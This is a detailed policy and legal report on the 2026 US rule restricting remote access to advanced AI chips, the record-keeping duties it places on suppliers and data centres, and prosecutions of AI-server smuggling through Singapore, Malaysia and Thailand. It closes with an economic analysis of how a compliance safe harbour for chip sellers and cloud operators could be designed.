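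The last of these is the broadest. Suppose a French developer rents 1,000 H100s from the hosting company and sells access to its chatbot to a carmaker in Shanghai. Under BIS's wording, the hosting company may be providing computing power "for" the carmaker. It is unclear whether all 1,000 chips would count towards the limit or only those that process the carmaker's queries. The hosting company can ask the developer who its customers are, but would have no direct dealings with them.

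#### The exception for recommender systems

No licence is needed if the restricted company uses the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things. The exception does not cover anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software.

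The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks it made. Katten warns that the preamble seems to contradict the exception, because under the preamble operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but will then need a licence. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

### The records a supplier must collect

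BIS's Note 3 to section 744.24(a)(1) requires a supplier to "obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the foreign data centre's own KYC checks. This information must cover whether any of the data centre's customers are under "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS wanted to catch companies that try to avoid the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

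Under BIS's *Know your customer guidance*, an exporter with no red flags has no duty to verify a customer's statements unless the EAR expressly require it. Note 3 appears to be such a requirement. A distributor must now ask about a data centre's customers even if the data centre is well known and has a spotless record.

BIS has not specified what information is "sufficient". The wording concerns the data centre's checks, so a description of its procedures and a signed statement of the results might be enough. A cautious distributor would want more, perhaps a list of large customers, their ultimate parents and the chips each customer can use, with supporting documents. The hosting company may not want to give this to a distributor that also supplies its competitors.

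It is also unclear how much Chinese ownership matters. BIS ties the licence requirement to the location of a company's headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters. The check in Note 3 is wider, since a Singapore start-up with a 10 percent shareholder in Shanghai is partly Chinese-owned even though its ultimate parent is not Chinese. Holland & Knight thinks the note extends the idea of an ultimate parent to include control. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further and describes companies that Chinese persons own or control as restricted companies in their own right. The suspended affiliates rule had a 50 percent threshold, but Note 3 has none, so a supplier that finds a Chinese minority shareholder should record who actually runs the company and why the supplier concluded that the parent is not Chinese.

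#### What happens if a data centre will not answer

If a data centre cannot or will not give sufficient information, that is a red flag. Unless the supplier resolves it "before proceeding", the red flag "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'", which triggers the licence requirement. The supplier must therefore get a satisfactory answer, obtain a licence or cancel the sale.

A distributor that ships in March and receives a reassuring customer list in April has resolved the red flag too late. On a literal reading, it needed a licence even if the data centre turned out to have no restricted customers, because the requirement depends on what the distributor knew or is presumed to have known when it shipped. BIS would have little reason to pursue such a case, but the distributor would still face some legal risk.

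The presumption also covers a data centre that is "unable" to answer, for example because its customers include resellers that will not name their own users. In practice, a data centre will have to require this information in its contracts. Katten recommends terms that ban use by restricted companies and resale to them, and that give the data centre rights to audit, suspend and terminate. It gives similar advice to lenders that finance data centres.

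#### Notices and later owners

According to Jones Day, a supplier that ships without a licence must also tell the recipient in writing that a licence will be necessary if the chips provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies, and that whoever uses or transfers them for that purpose must obtain it. The supplier must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's KYC guidance, according to National Law Review. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) places the duty in section 744.24(e).

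The notice helps honest buyers, but it is also evidence against them, because a hosting company that has received it can hardly argue that nobody told it about the rule. It could play the same part as the lawyers' guidance that AOS failed to circulate, although BIS would still have to prove what the company knew about its customer.

If a data centre starts with ordinary customers and later provides more than 12 million TPP to a restricted company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which needs a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies to whoever has the chips at the time, even if they took no part in the original export. Someone who buys second-hand servers from a front company therefore has the same duty as the first owner, but will probably never see a notice.

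Foreign products with only a small share of American content normally fall outside the EAR, but a company cannot use this allowance for a foreign-made server containing American chips if it knows that the chips are for a restricted use.

### If the customer lied

Suppose the hosting company has replaced its tainted servers with 128 new ones from a genuine distributor, giving it 1,024 H100s in one building. A start-up in Singapore wants 800 of them. It provides company records and an ownership chart naming two local founders, which the hosting company checks against the public register. Before shipping, the distributor collects the hosting company's file on the start-up, asks two sensible questions and gets answers. A year later, the founders turn out to have been fronts for an AI company in Hangzhou, which has had access to about 12.7 million TPP.

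The distributor probably did not break section 744.24. The section requires a licence only if the supplier had knowledge, and the distributor did not know that the start-up was Chinese or that this was highly probable. The same reasoning should protect the hosting company until it learned the truth, because the change of use also required a licence only if the company had knowledge.

This is good protection, but it is not a safe harbour. Missing information creates a presumption of knowledge, but BIS did not promise to treat a supplier with the right documents as lacking knowledge. It could still argue that something in the file, such as a payment from a bank in Hangzhou, made the truth highly probable. The distributor would then have to defend its judgement after the event, and its own file would show what it had seen.

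The outcome could be worse for the supplier if the customer lies about how it will use the computers rather than who it is. Suppose a large Chinese retailer identifies itself truthfully, and the supplier relies on the exception for recommender systems. The retailer runs its shop's recommendations by day and trains a chatbot at night. The knowledge requirement doesn't protect the supplier, because it knew that a restricted company would use more than 12 million TPP. The exception requires the retailer to use the computers exclusively for recommendations, so unless BIS reads it generously, the supplier exported without a required licence because it believed its customer. An operator cannot easily rule this out, since both jobs run on the same chips and a customer may encrypt its data.

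False ownership claims are also a risk under another part of the November rule. Advanced chips now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. A supplier that uses this exemption must report every month on the parties, their ultimate parents, the products and the quantities. WilmerHale notes that the licence requirement depends on the destination, whatever the use. It therefore applies whatever the supplier knows. A Florida front company like Janford Realtor could falsely claim to be the parent of a data centre in Malaysia. A distributor that relied on the claim would have made an unlicensed export however carefully it had checked, and its records could only reduce the fine.

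Once the hosting company learns about Hangzhou, it has knowledge, and continuing the service becomes a risk. It should reduce the start-up's access to below the limit or end it, which it can do without breaching its contract only if it reserved the right. The distributor will ask about this the next time the company orders servers, and the company must answer truthfully.

### Whether renting out a chip is an export

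BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that US agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. One reason may be that BIS had told companies something different for years.

In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Cloud companies worldwide relied on this advice.

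The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can answer that it still does not regulate the service. Section 744.24 controls the movement and use of hardware, and export law has long required licences for ordinary goods bound for a forbidden use. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", since restricted companies already needed a licence to receive the chips themselves. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar welcomed the control as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years.

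This answer is convincing for new shipments, because a distributor that sends servers to a data centre is exporting them and BIS can attach conditions to the export. It is weaker for chips already in place, where the owner and the building stay the same and only the customer changes. BIS relies on the existing definition of a transfer within a country, which includes a change in end use. But if letting a customer log in did not count as giving the customer anything in 2009, an operator can reasonably ask why it now counts as a transfer.

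#### Arrangements from before November

In the preamble, BIS wrote that the 2023 control "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments that restricted companies receive themselves. On this view, a data centre whose main remote user was Chinese may have needed a licence all along. BIS advised companies to disclose any violations voluntarily.

BIS's best argument is that the 2023 control covers chips exported "for" a restricted company, which is broader than "to" one. If a Chinese company pays for servers and has them installed in Malaysia under someone else's name, it is natural to say that the exporter shipped them for the Chinese company.

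The argument is much weaker for a customer that only rents. The 50 percent test appears in the 2026 preamble, not in the text of the 2023 control. BIS had also left its 2009 and 2014 opinions in place, and its May 2025 warning to foreign cloud providers focused on weapons and military intelligence. That focus would have been strangely narrow if most large Chinese rentals already needed a licence. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review treats them as retroactive.

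American courts generally expect an agency to give fair notice of a rule before punishing anyone for breaking it, so BIS could struggle to fine an operator that relied on its published opinions. An operator with such a customer still has to decide whether to disclose. Disclosure may lower a penalty, but it would also give BIS the facts of a case it might otherwise lose. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer first, which is sensible, especially for an operator that needs a licence for the same customer and will have to describe the arrangement in its application.

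#### The deadline of 17 February

A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November to continue, or face "future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates that the deadline is 17 February 2027 and stresses that the operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it.

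BIS did not define "significant volume". A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect that the term means more than 12 million TPP. WilmerHale points out a more basic problem, that BIS did not identify the prohibition these licences would lift. Section 744.24(a)(1) applies to exports and transfers, and an operator that has served the same Chinese customer on the same chips since 2024 has made neither since the rule began. BIS may be using the threat of future restrictions to get around this gap. Even if BIS cannot fine the operator for continuing, it can stop the next shipment of servers, and the rule lets it notify individual companies that they need a licence.

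The provision's wording also has no knowledge requirement. If the Singapore start-up had rented its 800 chips before November, the hosting company would not have known it needed a licence and would have missed the deadline. BIS would probably not punish the company for this, but it has made no commitment to that effect.

BIS argues that a 90-day deadline is more generous than an immediate ban, and that a longer one would let restricted companies finish training models the rule is meant to prevent. But operators do not control how fast BIS works. Public comments close on 19 January, which leaves BIS 29 days to correct the rule before operators have to comply.

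#### Did BIS need a new law?

BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict access to controlled technology through cloud services. Congress described the bill as an expansion of BIS's powers, and WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the change. The bill had not become law when the firm wrote on 18 November. Opponents of the rule can argue that BIS's support for the bill shows it did not already have this power.

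That argument has some force but is not conclusive. An agency may support a bill to remove doubt about a power it believes it has, and the 2018 export control Act covers transfers within foreign countries as well as exports. The rule is also narrower than a general power over cloud services, since it applies only to advanced chips and large amounts of computing.

A legal challenge would be difficult. The 2018 Act exempts most of BIS's work from the ordinary procedure for contesting agency rules in court. A challenger would therefore need to show that BIS's reading violates a clear command in the statute, which FedEx failed to do. The 2018 Act has no clear command against treating a new remote customer as a transfer. A company that BIS charges could still argue that the rule does not cover what it did, and an operator with chips installed before November 2026 would be in the best position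 to make that argument.

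## How AI chips got past documented checks

The November 2026 rule makes suppliers collect more information about data centres and their customers. In several recent criminal cases, however, the seller had obtained the statements it asked for, and prosecutors say the statements were false.

### From the designer to the data centre

Large cloud companies often buy directly from a server maker. Smaller buyers, such as the hosting company in the example, tend to go through a distributor and a reseller. Each party mostly checks the next one in the chain and relies on what that party says about everyone further along.

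| Party | What it typically checks |
| --- | --- |
| Chip designer, such as Nvidia | Its direct customers, and sometimes the final user of a large order |
| Server maker, such as Dell, Super Micro or Asus | The buyer's name against government lists, and a signed statement of who will use the servers; sometimes it audits the site |
| Distributor | The reseller's credit and company papers, and the end-user statement the reseller passes on |
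| Reseller | Its customer's company papers and payment |
| Operator of the data centre | The customers who rent its computers |

### False end users in Singapore

In February 2025 Singapore's authorities arrested nine people in raids and charged three of them with fraud. The investigation began with an anonymous tip-off, not a request from the United States, according to CNA's *2 men charged with fraud over alleged movement of Nvidia chips*.

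Most of the charges concern the Aperia group. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), its executives told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Li Ming, who controlled the company Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly told Super Micro that the company would keep the servers it bought and lease them out. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, puts the two sets of purchases at about 15,600 chips worth $390 million.

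The deception therefore came from the server makers' own customer, and the false documents concerned its plans. A search of the company register could not have shown that the stated plans were false. The police mention no warning sign that the suppliers noticed, though the customer's name, Luxuriate Your Life, might have prompted a question about its experience of leasing servers.

The servers went on to Malaysia. In March 2025 Singapore's law minister said he did not know whether they had stayed there. Prosecutors may not need to find out, because they have charged the defendants with lying to the suppliers, an offence that carries up to 20 years in prison. The end-user statements did not stop the sales, but they gave prosecutors grounds for a charge. Attestations about Russian oil can be used in a similar way.

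Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia, Dell, Super Micro or Asus of wrongdoing, The Edge Singapore reports. On 13 November 2026 they did charge two downstream companies that had bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, along with Shi Bingzhe, an officer of both. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* values the servers at more than $100 million. According to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy*, the companies allegedly had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. For each charge, each company faces a fine of up to S$1 million or twice the value of the proceeds, whichever is higher.

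For a deceived buyer, this is the most worrying charge in the case. Its wording lets prosecutors rely on what the buyer had reason to believe, which is closer to the EU's VAT test than to General Prohibition Ten. The reports do not explain what grounds the two companies had. Their next court hearing is on 4 January 2027. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports that Aperia's former chief executive and its companies are contesting all the charges against them.

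### Dummy servers in a rented warehouse

In the case US prosecutors announced in March 2026, the false customer allegedly had help from inside the manufacturer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* does not name the manufacturer, but one defendant, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board. Prosecutors say that he and a manager in Taiwan, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, identified as Company-1, to order servers. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. At least $510 million worth went there in a few weeks from late April 2025.

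False records showed Company-1 as the end user. The manufacturer also audited the servers in August 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants prepared for audits by filling storage sites with thousands of dummies, non-working replicas of servers that were already in China. The defendants allegedly reused some of the dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded the contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them. Prosecutors have not said whether the auditors or the inspector believed the dummies were real.

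Access to enough electricity would have been harder to fake. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. Since 7,000 H100s draw roughly 10 megawatts, 80,000 would need more than 110 megawatts. Prosecutors say Company-1 could neither store nor use that many servers. An honest buyer may keep servers in a warehouse while it waits for a building, but it should be able to show a contract for the power they will need.

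Super Micro is not a defendant. It has cut ties with all three men, and in August it said an independent review had found that its current senior management did not know of the scheme, according to UA.News' *In the US, Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. The company's compliance team may well have been deceived. But BIS can attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole firm, and Liaw was a senior vice president. If the allegations are true, Super Micro would find it harder than Dell to present itself as a victim.

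Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His sentencing is due in September 2027. Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw denies the charges, and his trial has moved to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

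### Payments that did not match the paperwork

Smugglers can also buy as domestic customers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* describes how straw buyers in Operation Gatekeeper allegedly told sellers that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. A sale inside the United States involves no export, so the seller has less reason to ask where the goods will end up. The chips were relabelled and given false customs descriptions later, in warehouses the sellers never saw.

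Investigators seized more than $50 million worth of chips, but prosecutors did not explain in their announcement how investigators found the network. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026. Two other men were in custody awaiting trial when prosecutors announced the case. One of them had allegedly discussed what story to tell the authorities to get detained goods released. Prosecutors did not name any of the sellers as a defendant in the announcement.

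Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. Similar payments appear in other cases. On 1 October 2026 the authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns a California computer company, on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), he allegedly gave manufacturers false papers showing users in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2024 his company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies. One order was for 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million. The packing list gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination, but an alleged accomplice later emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

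ALX Solutions, another California company, also received money from firms that its shipping papers did not mention, according to Morrison Foerster. Its founders set it up 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips it sold.

A smuggler can write any name on an end-user statement, but the money often comes from the real customer. However, the manufacturer usually sees only the payment from its direct buyer. The smuggler's bank sees the transfer from China but may know nothing about the servers. A buyer such as the hosting company sees neither payment, because it sends money rather than receiving it.

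### Two Thai orders that failed

Prosecutors in Atlanta brought a case in March 2026 over an order for servers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged*, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023 in the name of a Thai company. Chips in 600 of them needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate that the servers were not going there and later paid more than $20 million towards the order, but the servers were not released.

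In January 2024, in emails about an upcoming compliance review, English asked the server maker to add his two alleged partners to the thread. The server maker replied that one partner's company was based in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. The chip designer then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through. In April English tried to order 500 servers through a second Thai company, with another signed certificate, but that order also failed.

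Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off the authorities, according to The Daily Signal. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia argues that the case shows its due diligence works. It did work here, but against a weak plot in which the defendants apparently could not produce anyone in Thailand who would answer for the order. Company-1 had executives, a warehouse and allegedly a friend on the manufacturer's board, and it received billions of dollars' worth of servers from the company that had turned English away. The FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the Company-1 case. Both lessons are partly right, since the same kind of review stopped a clumsy fraud but not a well-organised one.

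### How many chips got through

These are only the detected cases. Epoch AI, which has made the most detailed attempt to estimate the rest, concludes with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (An H100 equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one.) The median is 660,000, or about a third of China's total AI computing power. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

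Epoch first added up the publicly alleged diversions and got about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Nearly 90 percent of that comes from two companies, Company-1 (141,000) and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed (111,000). Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 might have gone to China or might have an innocent explanation, so Epoch allows for anywhere from none to all of them having been diverted.

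Epoch then adjusted for false reports and undetected smuggling. A simplified version of the calculation shows what matters most:

- Three quarters of the Company-1 figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all the smaller cases come to about 190,000.
- Taking off a fifth for false or exaggerated reports leaves about 150,000.
- If a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, the true total is about 610,000. Epoch's own median for this method is 530,000.
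- If 80 percent comes to light, the total is about 190,000, and if only 10 percent does, it is about 1.5 million.

The answer depends mainly on the detection rate, which nobody knows. Epoch based its estimate of about 25 percent partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the range as 10 to 80 percent in its main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note.

Epoch's second method starts from the Chinese market and multiplies the estimated number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, which gives a median of about 700,000 chips. Epoch blended the results of the two methods. The results are close, which is encouraging, but this is weaker support than it looks because some of the same cases inform both and the dealer figures come largely from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. That study estimated that smugglers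 moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) also found 132 listings for controlled chips in a partial search of three Chinese online marketplaces, though sellers' claims about their stock are unreliable.

Customs data are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling, although customs offices also differ in how they classify goods and record their origin. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, also found 50 smaller diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server.

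Large-scale smuggling very probably happened, though the true figure could be half or twice Epoch's median. For buyers of second-hand servers, even the low end means tens of thousands of smuggled machines may be in circulation. Most are presumably in China, and nobody has estimated how many have been resold elsewhere.

### What BIS can inspect

BIS can visit a foreign buyer to see whether controlled goods are where they should be, which it calls an end-use check. It made roughly 1,500 of these checks worldwide in fiscal year 2023, across all kinds of controlled goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts. The whole agency had fewer than 600 staff at about that time, and a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Morrison Foerster reports that Congress has since raised the agency's budget by 23 percent for 2026, with several million dollars set aside for semiconductor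 enforcement.

One visit to a big buyer can cover thousands of servers, so the number of checks is less of a problem there than it looks. But the officer sees only what is there that day. A dishonest buyer can ship the servers out the next week, or fill the room with replicas if it has notice of the visit. No agency will send an officer to Kuala Lumpur for each one-server shipment of the kind C4ADS found.

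The November rule's new licences and monthly reports for Malaysia and four other countries will add to the work. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for its choice and questions whether licences will help more than better enforcement of the existing rules. The customs figures make the choice of Malaysia, at least, easy to defend. But a licence application also consists of documents, and Company-1 could have filled one in. Licensing lets BIS compare the application with its own intelligence, which is useful only if it has enough staff to do so.

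### Which checks worked

| Check | Where it helped | Where smugglers got round it, or tried to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed end-user statement | Gave Singapore's prosecutors a false statement to charge | Aperia, Company-1 and Lui's customers all allegedly had one |
| Contacting the end user independently | Stopped the first Thai order | Company-1's executives were allegedly in on the scheme |
| Site inspection | ALX failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore | Dummies staged for the manufacturer and the Commerce Department |
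| Serial-number audit | Nvidia's inventory at Megaspeed raised questions about 50,000 chips | Stickers moved onto dummies |
| Tips | Started the Singapore case; Nvidia and Super Micro reported the Thai orders | Useless if everyone who knows is being paid |

Court cases show that a check can be defeated, and how, but they are a poor basis for calculating how often that happens. Suppose that asking for a signed statement puts off 90 of every 100 dishonest buyers. The court cases would still come from the ten who signed, and the other 90 would rarely be heard of, because a company that turns down a suspicious order seldom announces it. Prosecutors also prefer cases with forged documents and incriminating messages, which are easier to prove, so smuggling that needed no forgery or left no messages is probably under-represented.

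Some checks were harder to defeat than others. A false statement took only a signature, while the dummy scheme took thousands of replicas, rented space and men with a hair dryer, whom cameras recorded. Checks that require the real machines to be present, running and drawing power are more expensive to fake, but they are also more expensive to carry out, and a small reseller will rarely be able to insist on them.

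Location verification would do some of this remotely. A server at a known place sends a challenge to the chip, which signs its answer with a key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the answer within 10 milliseconds of sending the challenge, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres. A chip in Hainan, in southern China, is almost 2,000 kilometres away and could not answer that quickly. A slow answer does not establish where the chip is, since the network may be congested, and a chip that is switched off or disconnected gives no answer.

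In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built location-verification software that customers could choose to install. Smugglers will not install it, so it would mainly let honest operators prove where their chips are. None of the prosecutions described here depended on it, and there is no public record yet of how well it works against someone trying to cheat. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, a method better suited to investigating a known suspect than to monitoring routine trade.

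None of this would have helped the hosting company much. Its 64 servers were real and in its own building in Europe, so they would have passed a site inspection, a power check and a location test. The problem was their history. Asking the manufacturer about the serial numbers before paying would probably have exposed the reseller, provided the manufacturer was willing to tell a stranger that the servers belonged to somebody else.

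## Designing a safe harbour for chip sales and rented compute

Asking a manufacturer about 64 serial numbers costs very little, but visiting a data centre in Malaysia to count servers costs much more. Whether companies do either depends partly on what legal benefit they get in return. Economists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly in the context of accidents, and much of what they found applies to chip sales.

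### Care and the volume of sales

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compared two rules for people whose activities can harm others. Under strict liability they pay for any harm they cause, while under negligence they pay only if they took less than due care. If courts set the standard of care correctly, both rules lead people to take the right amount of care, but people do more of the activity under negligence. For example, a careful driver will drive more if he doesn't have to pay for the accidents that still happen.

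A safe harbour works like a negligence rule in which the legislator spells out due care in advance. Sellers can therefore be expected to make only the listed checks, and to accept some risky orders that they would refuse if they were liable for every diversion. The public, which export controls protect, can do nothing to prevent a diversion, and Shavell's comparison of negligence with strict liability favours strict liability in such cases. But the comparison leaves out legal costs and risk aversion, and its result depends on whoever does the harm actually paying for it.

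### A $30 million order

In this invented example, a distributor receives a $30 million order for servers, and there is a 5 percent chance that the buyer is false. Checking the buyer's papers costs $10,000 and catches 40 percent of false buyers. A site visit with an audit of serial numbers costs $100,000 and catches 90 percent. If the servers are diverted and the authorities find out, the distributor pays a $60 million penalty, twice the value of the order.

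The table shows the distributor's expected cost under strict liability, which is the cost of the check plus the average penalty.

| Check | Orders diverted | Expected cost if 30% of diversions lead to a penalty | Expected cost if 2% do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | $900,000 | $60,000 |
| Papers only | 3% | $550,000 | $46,000 |
| Site visit and serial audit | 0.5% | $190,000 | $106,000 |

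At a detection rate of 30 percent, the distributor chooses the site visit. If the law then adds a safe harbour for anyone who checks the papers, the distributor switches to the paper check, which costs $10,000 and carries no risk of a penalty. Diversion rises from five to 30 shipments per thousand orders.

A safe harbour for the site visit does less damage. The distributor still makes the visit, and its expected cost falls from $190,000 to $100,000. But it may accept more orders, because an order that brings in $150,000 of profit before this cost is worth accepting with the safe harbour but not under strict liability.

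At a detection rate of 2 percent, the distributor checks only the papers even under strict liability. A safe harbour for the site visit doesn't change this, because the visit costs $100,000 and the paper check costs $46,000, including the risk of a penalty. The safe harbour moves the distributor from the paper check to the site visit only when between 5 and 6 percent of diversions lead to a penalty. With or without it, the distributor prefers the paper check below that range and the site visit above it.

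The table leaves out the profit that the distributor loses when a check exposes a false buyer. That profit hardly matters at 30 percent, where each diverted order costs the distributor an average of $18 million in penalties. At 2 percent the average is $1.2 million, or 4 percent of the price, so a distributor with a larger margin would be better off not finding out.

### Which detection rate is realistic

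The 2 percent column is probably more accurate for sellers that made some effort and were lied to, because the distributor's calculation depends on how often a deceived seller pays a penalty. That is rarer than smuggling coming to light, which Epoch AI guesses happens about a quarter of the time, a rate that looks closer to the 30 percent case. Singapore's prosecutors have not accused Dell, Super Micro or Asus of wrongdoing, and BIS does not appear to have announced a penalty against TSMC.

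In theory, a higher penalty would make the distributor choose the site visit. At 2 percent, the penalty would have to exceed $180 million, but the civil maximum for this order is $60 million. Raising it that far would also do little more to deter a distributor that could not pay $180 million.

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies two weaknesses of liability: people may never face a claim for the harm they do, and they may be unable to pay for it. Both strengthen the case for direct rules about precautions. For chips, such rules would require the site visit for large orders and fine sellers that skip it, whether or not anything was diverted. A missing visit is much easier to discover than a smuggled server. If BIS inspected the files of one seller in ten, a fine of a little over $600,000 would be enough to make the distributor in the example choose the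 visit. A safe harbour could then reward sellers that comply, but the duty and the inspections would provide most of the incentive to make the visit.

### Which checks should qualify

Companies will tend to do only the checks a safe harbour lists, so it should list only checks that are hard to fake. In June 2025, CNAS proposed "compliance-plus" measures that, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025), included verifying customers' addresses, banning resale by contract and regularly auditing distributors' sales data. The audits look the most useful because they rely on records that the final customer does not control, whereas a front company would readily sign a ban on resale.

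Instead of listing specific checks, the law could require "reasonable inquiry" and leave the details open, as the proposed US procurement rule on Chinese chips does. An open standard adapts better when smugglers learn to fake a particular check, but a company may have to wait for a dispute to learn whether its inquiry was reasonable. For AI servers, a list seems better, provided BIS can change it quickly.

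The checks should also depend on the size of the order. In the example, the site visit costs $90,000 more than the paper check and reduces diversion by 2.5 percentage points. If each dollar's worth of diverted hardware does a dollar of harm, the visit is worthwhile for orders above $3.6 million. For a single $300,000 server, it would prevent an average of $7,500 in diversion, so a serial-number check and a look at who is paying would have to suffice. The dollar-for-dollar assumption is crude, and if diverted chips do ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to $360,000.

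Any limit gives people a reason to split their orders. When banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, customers began to make several smaller ones. A limit for chips would need to apply to a customer's total orders over a year or so, including those of related companies.

### Whom to protect, and from what

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) argues that it makes sense to hold people liable for misconduct they could have prevented where penalties cannot deter the wrongdoers themselves, and where these gatekeepers can stop them reliably, even if they look for a laxer one. Chip distributors clearly meet the first condition, since front companies vanish. They meet the second less well, because a smuggler whom one distributor turns away can try another. One remedy is to protect distributors only if they tell BIS about the suspicious orders they refuse.

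The companies in the chain fear different losses and have access to different evidence.

| Who | What it can check fairly cheaply | What it most needs protection from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer of servers | Serial numbers, the seller's history | Seizure, and the ban on using tainted goods |
| Distributor | The site, its power supply, who pays | Fines and denial orders |
| Cloud operator | The customer's owners, patterns of use | Fines for past service, and refusal of future shipments |

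The hosting company needs permission to run the 64 servers more than it needs protection from fines, since buying them in good faith was probably not a violation. A safe harbour could grant that permission automatically from the day the company notifies BIS, on condition that the servers stay where they are, BIS may inspect them and no restricted company uses them. It would also have to bind the customs authorities, or the government could still seize the servers under laws with no innocent-owner defence.

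Protecting buyers would help smugglers a little, because people pay more for goods they can safely keep. The law could remove most of this benefit by protecting only buyers who confirmed the serial numbers with the manufacturer before they paid. It would then have to require manufacturers to answer these requests, which it does not do now.

Cloud operators are the easiest to protect without much risk to the public. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that nobody can recall an exported chip, but a provider can switch off remote access at any time. The law could excuse an operator for having served a false customer if the operator cut off access within, say, a day of learning the truth. The customer would keep any models it had already trained, so the operator would still need to have checked the customer properly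 at the start.

Distributors probably fear a denial order more than a fine. A sensible safe harbour would rule out both for a sale that met its conditions, while leaving BIS free to demand more checks on later sales. People who knew the truth should remain criminally liable.

### Red flags

A seller should lose protection if it ignored a warning sign, but a vague version of this condition can make the protection worthless. According to Mayer Brown (2025), BIS's red flags for AI chips include an unknown delivery address and a customer that shares premises with a restricted party, and ignoring a red flag may be evidence of a "reason to know" about a violation. If BIS could also cite unlisted circumstances, a distributor could never be sure it was protected. The 2004 proposal had a similar weakness.

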